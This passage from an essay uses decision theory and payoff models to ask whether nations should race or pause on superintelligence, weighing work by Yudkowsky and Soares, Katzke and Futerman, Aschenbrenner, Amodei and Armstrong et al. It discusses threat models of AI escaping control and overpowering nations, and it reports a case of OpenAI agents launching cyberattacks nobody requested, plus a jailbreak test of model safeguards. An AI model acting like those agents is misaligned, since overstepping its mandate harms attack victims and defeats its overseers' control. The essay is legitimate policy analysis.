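Someone who is almost sure that nobody will solve alignment in time can ignore the left-hand column. Yudkowsky and Soares take this position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that they consider the outcome an "easy call", even though the details are hard to predict. In the same way, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without knowing its moves. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give today's researchers "almost no chance of success" at alignment and conclude that it doesn't matter whether the good guys or the bad guys build the system.

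Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that figure is right and building superintelligence costs more than 0.5% of the value of the prize, stopping is the better choice whatever the rival does. A government that shared Yudkowsky's estimate could therefore stop without a treaty. It would still face a 99.5% chance of doom while its rival continued, so it would also have a strong reason to try to stop its rival. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban with monitoring, backed by military force if necessary.

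Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that the case for restraint depends on the odds. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, they suggest that people who expect countries to break a ban are imagining a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some country might be reckless enough to try at those odds. In the two-country model, trying would even be rational if the rival had paused, unless doom were more than 19 times as bad as winning was good. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real odds are far worse, so they would disagree with such a government mostly about the value of p.

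Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that anyone can be so confident yet. The three questions are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before superintelligence arrives. Someone who is 90% sure of the pessimistic answer to each question, given the pessimistic answers to the others, would put the overall probability of doom at about 73%. To reach 99.5%, they would have to be about 99.8% sure of each answer.

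Kraus's main reason for hope is that people could use AI systems to speed up alignment research, with each generation helping to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. They add that tests on systems too weak to kill everyone can't show how a stronger one will behave, just as tests on Earth can't guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus objects that this assumes a sharp break between the two kinds of system, which is far from certain. Without such a break, researchers could learn from their mistakes. The objection doesn't make alignment likely, but it makes 99.5% hard to defend.

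*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a critical blogger, defends the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book about what would happen if anyone built superintelligence with modern methods. But it also argues that it would be a mistake for a non-expert to finish the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, whose view comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find them. A president or a general secretary is also a non-expert, and would need better grounds than one book for believing that the country has nothing to gain by racing.

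Tegmark's position is less extreme. In *The Hopium Wars*, he predicts that AGI will "probably" arrive before anyone can align or control it, and calls a timely solution "highly unlikely" if companies just keep scaling up quickly. Such probabilities could easily be high enough for a country to prefer pausing if its rival also pauses. But they don't make pausing better than racing when the rival races, unless racing is costly or pausing changes what the rival does.

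Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This agrees with the formula for p*, the threshold above which a country prefers to pause if its rival does, since p* falls as D rises. The formula also includes W because whether a country should stop depends on what it would give up, as well as on how serious the risk is.

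### "If we don't build it, they will"

People who favour racing often make a dominance argument of their own. They argue that if the rival is going to build superintelligence, it is better to build it first, and that if the rival isn't, it is better still to have it alone. Above p*, the second claim is false, because racing against a paused rival has a negative expected payoff. People who say "If we don't build it, they will" avoid this problem by denying that the rival will ever pause.

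Even when racing is better in both cases, the argument can fail. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, explain why with the example of smoking. Someone who enjoys smoking could reason that they will either get cancer or not, and that in both cases they will have had more fun if they smoked. Smoking then looks dominant, but the reasoning fails because smoking makes cancer more likely. Dominance reasoning is safe only when a person's choice does not affect which situation they end up in.

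Dominance reasoning about a race between governments could have the same flaw. In the two-country model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma at a 5% probability of misalignment. If the rival copies whatever the country does, the country is choosing between a mutual race, worth −4.5, and a mutual pause, worth 0, so it should pause. Pausing can be better even if the copying is imperfect. Pausing alone is worth −14, so if racing is certain to make the rival race, pausing is better as long as it reduces the chance of the rival racing to below about 32%.

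In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark predicts that an American sprint would prompt a Chinese one. That is only half of what this argument needs, because China might race even if the West stopped. The online essay *Winning arms races* describes how a country that races to beat its rivals can create the race it wanted to avoid. If only one side were racing at first, it would probably win, but its success would show everyone else that AGI was possible and give them a reason to hurry before it was too late.

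The influence also has to be real, because two governments can make the same choice without either affecting the other. If American and Chinese officials think alike, an American decision to pause might be good evidence that China is pausing too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses a prisoner's dilemma between isolated twins, in which cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign the other twin will cooperate but doesn't cause them to. On the causal view, each twin should ignore the sign and defect.

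In the two-country model, each government chooses without seeing what the other does, like the isolated twins. Real governments can watch construction sites, spy on laboratories, copy published research and threaten each other, so one government's decision can influence the other's. The strength and direction of this influence are empirical questions. A rival might respond to a pause by pausing too, or might see a chance to overtake. Schmidtz and Wright argue that someone who can't rule out such influence still has reason to take it into account.

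### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, doesn't need probabilities, so it might appeal if nobody can say how likely misalignment is. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses situations in which people can describe the possible outcomes but can't say how likely they are, and includes AI as a possible example. It finds maximin seriously flawed in such situations, though tempting.

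If the rival might race, a country deciding alone faces a worst case of −90 whether it races or pauses, so maximin favours neither choice. If the two countries decide together, the worst case is −90 if they race and 0 if they pause, so maximin favours the pause, provided it is certain to hold. If one side might cheat in secret, doom is still possible under a pause, and the worst cases are equal again.

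A related rule, minimax regret, gives a different result. It selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) defines regret as how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision for the same scenario. If a country races while its rival pauses and alignment is unsolved, it ends up 90 units worse off than if it had paused too. If it pauses, its regret is at most 20 units, which happens if the rival races, alignment is solved and the country would have won. The rule therefore favours pausing unilaterally. But if the rival is certain to race, racing can never cause regret, so the rule favours racing. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the rival will pause switches the recommendation back to pausing, which is a good reason not to rely on the rule.

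Maximin is just as insensitive to the odds. Under maximin, countries should pause together even if the risk of doom is one in a billion, and no country should have tested an atomic bomb, however confident Bethe was that the atmosphere wouldn't catch fire. Schmidtz and Wright suggest a more moderate rule. They imagine a person who can get a small benefit only by accepting an unknown chance of catastrophe, and who refuses until sure that the chance is below, say, one in a thousand. This person doesn't need to know the exact probability, only whether it is safely below the limit. A government could use p* in the same way, racing against a paused rival only if it was confident that the risk was below p*. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build, but the government still needs a view about the probability.

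### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman try to argue against racing without estimating the risk. They accept the assumptions that people use to justify racing and argue that these assumptions imply racing would be disastrous. The main assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage, enough to overpower every other country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, and calls the advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival.

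A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in military capability. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up, or see the leap coming and intervene. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since no country has a decisive advantage over one that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman describe three barriers that a country starting such a project would face before it could achieve a meaningful victory.

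The first is war, because a nuclear-armed rival about to lose its deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. The builder could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what it was doing, but then it would have no race to win. It could also avoid an attack by keeping the project secret, but that would be difficult at such a scale. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves, but only if the race was so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. The builder would also lose its lead if rivals could steal its research, and preventing the theft would give them more reason to attack.

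The second barrier is loss of control. A system that could overpower the armies of the great powers could also overpower the country that built it, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would also make loss of control more likely. If capabilities increase suddenly, safety methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working, and researchers will have little time to develop new ones. Competition also pushes governments to move money and people from safety to capabilities.

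Even a country that kept control of the system would face the third barrier, the concentration of power. Whoever ran the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. They could stage a coup, and a project run quickly and in secret would give the public little chance to prevent one. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

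Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma. But their payoff table represents a different game under the usual convention, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| What happens | Payoff to one country, row player first | Payoff to one country, column player first |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 10 |
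| It cooperates and its rival defects | 2 | 0 |
| It defects and its rival cooperates | 0 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

If the row player's payoff is listed first, cooperating is strictly dominant. A country gets 10 instead of 0 if its rival cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival defects, so it should stop racing whatever its rival does, and no treaty is needed. If the column player's payoff is listed first, a country whose rival defects gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, which is the trust dilemma that the text describes. The mismatch is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the argument, because the numbers are only illustrative. In the version that fits the text, a country should cooperate if it thinks the probability that its rival will cooperate is more than one-ninth.

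Katzke and Futerman write that they "do not take a position on the likelihood of loss of control". They don't need one to argue that losing control would be catastrophic, since that follows from how powerful the system would have to be. But p* depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is, and a decisive advantage increases both. If the value of winning (W) rises from 10 to 20 and the harm from doom (D) rises from 90 to 180, p* is still 10%.

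Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race makes loss of control more likely also doesn't show that the risk is high enough to stop a government from building. A sudden leap might raise the risk from 1% to 5%, which would still be acceptable to a government with a threshold of 10%. They say a "non-negligible" risk is enough for both countries to prefer restraint, but whether a risk is negligible depends on how much risk a government will accept. In their own example, a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control still builds because it fears China more.

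The other two barriers help push the risk of failure past the threshold. If a project had a 10% chance of failing at each barrier it reached, its overall chance of failure would be about 27%. That figure can replace p only if a war or a coup would be as bad as doom, which some governments would deny. Concentrated power also lowers the threshold by making victory less valuable to a democracy. If it halved W from 10 to 5, with D at 90, p* would fall from 10% to about 5%. But a leader who expected to hold that power might value victory more, and an authoritarian government might see no loss.

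Someone who wants to race could answer that progress will be gradual enough for engineers to find and fix problems on the way. Katzke and Futerman reply that gradual progress would also let rivals keep up, which would remove the decisive advantage and with it the main reason for racing. This is a good reply, but it works less well against a government that would settle for a modest lead. Such a government would be racing for a smaller benefit, perhaps at a smaller risk, and would have to estimate both to tell whether racing was worthwhile.

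## Whether a more careful winner would escape the argument

So far, p has been the probability that the first superintelligence causes doom, whoever builds it. Many people who favour racing think that a careful country is less likely to lose control than a careless one, and that their own country would be the careful one. If they are right, their country also lowers the risk of doom by staying in the race, because it might keep a more reckless rival from finishing first.

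### The case for a careful leader

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks good choices can make the risk very small, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

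Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a House committee a reason to expect better choices from democracies: "AI systems are a reflection of the societies that build them" (Clark, 2025). His claim is mostly about which goals a country would want its systems to have. Alignment also requires getting those goals into the system, and a democracy with good goals could still fail at that.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, has more direct evidence. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety tests by 2025. When US government testers used a common trick to get round models' safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But refusing such requests protects against misuse, and the argument concerns a model that escapes its builders'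 control. The missing test results are more relevant, though a laboratory can run tests without publishing them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and cites the evidence while arguing for tighter limits on their access to chips.

The American record isn't reassuring either. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents launching cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The evidence suggests that American laboratories test and publish more, but it doesn't show how much less likely they would be to lose control of a superintelligence.

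Aschenbrenner's case depends more on time than on national character. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it for safety. The alliance might delay for six months during an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly design better ones, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. He thinks this would be possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He considers a safety treaty fanciful, so he sees such a lead as the main, and perhaps only, hope of avoiding disaster.

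Amodei's 2024 "entente" strategy also depended on democracies getting ahead, and he was long sceptical about slowing down. In a ChinaTalk interview, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". As recently as January 2026 he considered a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026).

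By September Amodei had changed his mind, because of the OpenAI incident and because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he still thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

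### What a difference in care is worth

The two-country model can give each country's system a different chance of causing doom. Let W and L both be 1 and D be 9, so that p* is still 10%. Suppose the country's own system would have a 20% chance of causing doom, and its rival's a 30% chance.

| Who finishes first | Calculation | Average payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| The country itself | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 | −1.0 |
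| Its rival | 0.7 × (−1) − 0.3 × 9 | −3.4 |

If both race and each is equally likely to finish first, the country gets the average of the two payoffs, −2.2. If it pauses while its rival races, the rival is sure to finish first and the country gets −3.4. Racing is therefore better by 1.2 units.

Less than half of that advantage comes from being more careful. If both countries had a 30% risk, racing would be worth −2.7, still 0.7 better than pausing, because the country would have an even chance of winning. Racing would remain better until the country's own risk reached 44%. A government that is sure its rival will race could therefore justify racing even if it were more reckless than the rival.

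Being more careful than the rival also isn't enough to justify racing when the rival would pause. Racing alone is worth −1, which is less than the 0 from a joint pause, and the country should race only if its own risk is below 10%. Much of the disagreement between Tegmark and Amodei is about whether a joint pause is possible.

The same numbers support Aschenbrenner's view of leads. Suppose a delay would cut the country's own risk from 20% to 10% but lower its chance of finishing first by 20 percentage points. A country that starts with a 90% chance of winning improves its average payoff from −1.24 to −1.02 by delaying. In an even race, the same delay lowers the payoff from −2.2 to −2.38. The extra safety matters only if the country wins, so it is worth more to a country that is likely to win.

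### What racing does to the risk

These calculations assume that the rival is equally dangerous whether or not anyone races against it. Without a competitor, the rival might proceed more slowly. Suppose its chance of causing doom would then be only 10%, while a race would raise that chance to 30% and the country's own to 25%.

If the country races, it gets 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9, or −1.5, when it finishes first and −3.4 when its rival does, for an average of −2.45. If it pauses, it gets 0.9 × (−1) − 0.1 × 9, or −1.8. Pausing is now better, even though the rival will build superintelligence and the country would have been the more careful builder.

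The result changed because pausing lowered the rival's risk. If the country's own risk had stayed at 20%, racing would be worth −2.2, still worse than pausing. If the rival's risk had been 30% whether or not there was a race, pausing would be worth −3.4, and racing would be better even with the country's own risk at 25%.

More generally, let a be the country's own risk in a race, b its rival's risk in a race, and c its rival's risk when unopposed. With these stakes and an even race, racing is better when:

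5a + 4b < 1 + 8c

If a is 25% and b is 30%, pausing is better only if the rival's unopposed risk is below about 18%. The two sides therefore need to estimate both how careful each country is now and how much more careful China would be if America stopped.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives two reasons to expect racing to have a large effect. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from systems at each level of capability. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because discovering that a system is dangerous doesn't help if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

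Anthropic agrees that a close race is dangerous. It expects that companies in both countries would release models faster and test them less, and that governments would avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. But it wants America to extend its lead, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want countries to stop racing.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Chinese companies would still compete with one another if every American company stopped, and Amodei himself says that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. More time also helps only if people can use it to solve alignment. If alignment is far beyond them, an unopposed rival would be nearly as likely to fail as a hurried one.

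An informal simulation posted on an online forum assumed that the effect was small, and found that racing was slightly better. It was a Monte Carlo simulation, which means that it drew each uncertain quantity at random many times and averaged the results. It gave extinction a value of 0 and a successful international project, with no time pressure, a value of 1. The other central estimates were:

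| Who builds first | Average chance of doom | Value if there is no doom |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, unopposed | 15% | 0.85 |
| An international project | 2% | 1.00 |

Racing was worth about 0.75 on average, and leaving China to build alone was worth about 0.72. In the simulation, the United States could also campaign for an international project instead of racing. The campaign was worth slightly less than racing if it had a 10% chance of success, and more if it had a 20% chance. The two options were equal at about 13%.

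That break-even point depends on the United States winning only about 53% of the simulated races. The simulation treated it as roughly a year ahead, but drew the two countries' dates independently from very wide ranges, so the lead hardly mattered. If the United States always won, racing would be worth 0.855, and the campaign would need more than a 50% chance of success to match it. However, the simulation used risk figures meant to reflect a typical reader's views. Its author was far more pessimistic, putting the chance of doom at about 60% overall, mostly from scenarios with a race, and 45% without a race. With those figures, not racing would be clearly better.

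### Racing to the Precipice

In the example above, the effect of racing on each country's risk was an assumption. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead work out how much safety each competitor would choose to give up.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.5, and loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.7. The less capable team wins by taking more risk, and its AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

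Success is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so a team doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level, s. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal when:

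s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The table below shows the model's results when μ is 2, which means that differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
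| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk in this model, and more teams usually increase it. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and they are less likely to win against many others.

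The effect of information is more surprising, because the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, than when they do. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an extra reason to cut corners. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the conditions. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both. Armstrong and colleagues also note that keeping progress secret can make it harder to build trust, so secrecy may reduce one danger while increasing another.

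When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team's safety level is its lead divided by e. Suppose its lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its safety below 0.3, and would then have less than a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If the second team lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.3, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would try to overtake it.

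This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a larger lead allows more caution, and it also shows that reducing enmity can too. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 allows the same extra safety as doubling the lead, and it doesn't require anyone to go faster.

Enmity corresponds to (W+L)/(W+D) in the two-country model. If W and L are 1 and D is 9, enmity is 0.2, and two teams that didn't know their capabilities would choose complete safety as long as μ was at least 0.4. Countries that considered doom nine times as bad as defeat would therefore have little reason to cut corners in this model, unless ability hardly mattered. This is much less race pressure than the earlier example assumed. The pressure is greater if governments fear defeat nearly as much as doom, or don't believe that cutting corners is dangerous.

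A more basic limitation is the model's assumption that any team can eliminate the risk by choosing a safety level of 1. Tegmark denies that anyone knows how to do this with superintelligence, however slowly they work. The model also leaves out the option of not building, so it can compare careful and reckless races but can't show whether racing is better than pausing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including the assumption that every team feels the same enmity towards every other.

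### Whether a leader would spend its lead

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment, but only as long as America keeps its lead. In May, Anthropic gave an uncertain estimate that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Unless the lead was much longer than several months, it would run out before the alignment research was finished.

Anthropic therefore wants to lengthen the lead. It thinks that tighter export controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at ten times China's. But trying to hold China back may also increase the enmity that makes races dangerous. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to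 sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them, and Beijing responded by calling his plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

A lead also gives a country time to be careful only if the country can keep it. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or even a finished AGI. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would protect a company from a determined and well-resourced state. Most AI companies were thought to be at level two or three in 2025. If a rival stole the leader's technology just after the leader slowed down, the leader would be in the close race it had tried to avoid.

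It is also unclear whether a leader would want to use up its lead by slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race, is preparing to go public, and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the opposite complaint, that slowing down would help Beijing.

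Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over how others behave but also speeds up the whole field. He replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The company has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which could let them check whether it is being careful. That is better evidence than a promise, though evaluators who report a problem can't make a company wait.

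### What the lead would win

The case for leading also assumes that the winner gets something worth the risk. *Situational Awareness* compares the winner's advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's and defeated the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks swarms of tiny drones might find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, so that a lead of a year or two would be decisive.

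Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. They suggest that a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Theft or sabotage by rivals would make it hard to get far enough ahead. They argue that a decisive advantage is less likely than racers suppose, though they don't claim it is impossible.

Racers can reply that an intelligence explosion would turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that this might happen but, like *The Manhattan Trap*, argues that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely. It would also make it hard for a winner to be both decisively ahead and careful, because the faster AI improves, the more of its advantage the leader gives up by spending six months of its lead on safety.

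If the winner's advantage would be modest, both W and L are smaller. A smaller W lowers p*, as it did when concentrated power made victory less valuable. If both builders have the same risk, halving W and L also halves the benefit of racing when the rival is racing too. Doubts about a decisive advantage therefore weaken the reasons to fear a Chinese victory as much as the reasons to want an American one.

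Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a careful builder could solve alignment and still face catastrophe. Besides the wars and coups that Katzke and Futerman describe, society could break down under a rapid series of disruptions. People might also gradually hand over control to AI, because anyone who refused would be at a disadvantage. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, negotiations and public debate, which are hard to speed up.

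Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma that racers assume. They reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the extra risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. A joint pause is worth 3, so they conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it ties with pausing if the rival pauses and is worth 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their conclusion holds only if racing alone is worth less than 3. The dangers they describe could easily justify a further cut, since several of them would remain even if only one country were racing.

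Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the US is supposed to lead in. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories and electricity, and a higher test score wouldn't produce any drones. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it is a specific difference in capability that lasts long enough to use and that the other side can't counter.

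Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself in the September essay by warning that people could lose control of AI but treating it as an obedient tool of governments when he discusses China. This is only partly fair, because Amodei considers both outcomes for China. He writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided those risks. His confidence in the American companies is harder to defend, given the incidents he describes in the same essay.

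Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard worries that a large lead could provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. As the American lead grew, China could conclude that it was running out of time to act. Aschenbrenner would answer that a narrow lead is more dangerous, because neither side could risk slowing down. If both dangers are real, any lead long enough to leave time for safety work may also be long enough to alarm the rival.

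Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider that case unrealistic because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They also didn't think, in 2025, that a race to AGI had begun. The evidence for this second reason has since weakened. In September 2026, Trump rejected calls to slow down and said that whoever wins AI wins, according to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). Racing can also be the better choice when the rival isn't certain to race. With the original risks of 20% and 30%, and a rival that is equally dangerous with or without competition, racing is better whenever the rival is more than about 45% likely to race.

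## What a pause by one country would achieve

In the two-country model, a country that stops developing superintelligence while its rival carries on does nothing to prevent doom and only gives up its chance of winning.

This result assumes that only the first superintelligence can cause doom, and that a pause by one country doesn't affect when its rival finishes or how safe the rival's system is. Neither assumption is obviously true, and dropping either one can make pausing alone worthwhile.

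### One system fewer

If two countries race, both might build a superintelligence. Even if the winner's is aligned, the loser could finish an unaligned one a few months later. Let r be the chance that the loser's unaligned system causes doom despite the winner's aligned one. The two-country model has so far assumed that r is 0, meaning the winner's system always stops the loser's.

Suppose each country's system is unaligned with probability p, independently of the other. The second system adds to the danger only if the first is aligned, the second is not, and the winner fails to stop it. If r is the chance that the winner fails to stop an unaligned second system, the added risk is (1−p) × p × r. A pause by one country removes this risk. If p is 20% and r is 100%, pausing cuts the chance of doom from 36% to 20%.

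In return, the country gives up its even chance of winning. That costs it something only if the rival's system is aligned, which has a probability of 1−p. The same factor appears in the benefit and in the cost, so it cancels. With W and L at 1, pausing is the better reply to a racing rival when:

p × r × D > 1

| Chance that a loser's unaligned system causes doom (r) | Pausing is better if D = 9 and p is | Pausing is better if D = 99 and p is |
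|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 11% | above 1% |
| 0.5 | above 22% | above 2% |
| 0.25 | above 44% | above 4% |
| 0 | never high enough | never high enough |

When r is 1, the suicide-race argument holds almost as strongly as its boldest supporters would like. With D at 9, a country prefers to pause once the risk passes 10% (p*) if its rival has paused, or 11% if its rival is racing. Above 11%, each country should pause whatever the other does, even without a treaty.

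r depends on how completely the winner would dominate. A system that could disable a nuclear arsenal could presumably shut down an unfinished project in a data centre, so people who expect a decisive advantage should think r is small. Doubts about a decisive advantage strengthen the case for stopping alone in two ways. A winner with only a modest lead may be unable to stop the loser, so r is larger, and losing is also less of a disaster. Halving W and L to 0.5 lowers the threshold at r = 0.25 from 44% to 22%.

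The loser also has some control over r. A country that lost to an aligned superintelligence could abandon its own project, in which case its decision to race would have added no danger. But a government facing domination might be especially willing to gamble on an untested system. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the race ends with the first superintelligence. They list this as a limitation, since a loser might carry on, which would change both the risk and each country's best strategy.

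More than two countries might join the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of them could compete with the leading American and Chinese laboratories, but a middle power might still consider trying. If p is 20% and r is 1, a fifth racer raises the chance of doom from 59% to 67%, a smaller increase than the second racer caused. But the fifth racer has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so with D at 9, staying out is the better choice once p passes about 5%.

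### Failures that coincide

These figures overstate the benefit of pausing if the two countries build their systems in similar ways. Suppose their methods were identical, so that either both systems were aligned or neither was. If the first were unaligned, it would cause doom before the second could make a difference. If the first were aligned, the second would be too. In both cases the second system would add no risk, so one country's pause would not reduce the risk.

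If the two systems are only partly similar, the effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two failures, the chance that the second system is unaligned when the first is aligned falls from p to p/2. When r is 1 and D is 9, this doubles the threshold for pausing from 11% to 22%.

American and Chinese developers share a great deal. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that borrowing goes both ways, and that prominent American developers have launched products built on Chinese open models. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that researchers who change employers often take their knowledge of techniques across borders (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

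A company that trains its model on a rival's answers can pick up skills without the rival's precautions, and DeepSeek's models have had much weaker safeguards than American ones of similar ability. Different developers' alignment failures will tend to coincide if alignment depends mostly on the basic method of training, but if it depends mostly on the care each developer takes, the failures will be more independent and a second racer will be more dangerous.

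### Buying time

If the leader stops, nobody builds superintelligence until a follower catches up. That delay is reason enough to pause for someone who thinks doom is certain once anyone builds it, because the country loses D either way and it is better to lose it later. For everyone else, the case for pausing depends on whether people could use the extra time to make the rival's system safer.

Tan argues that a country does not change the chance of catastrophe by waiting. That is true when both countries are ready to deploy. Tan's equations compare deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, so the amount of safety research is the same in both cases. A country that is several months ahead has a different choice, because if it waits, neither country deploys until the rival catches up.

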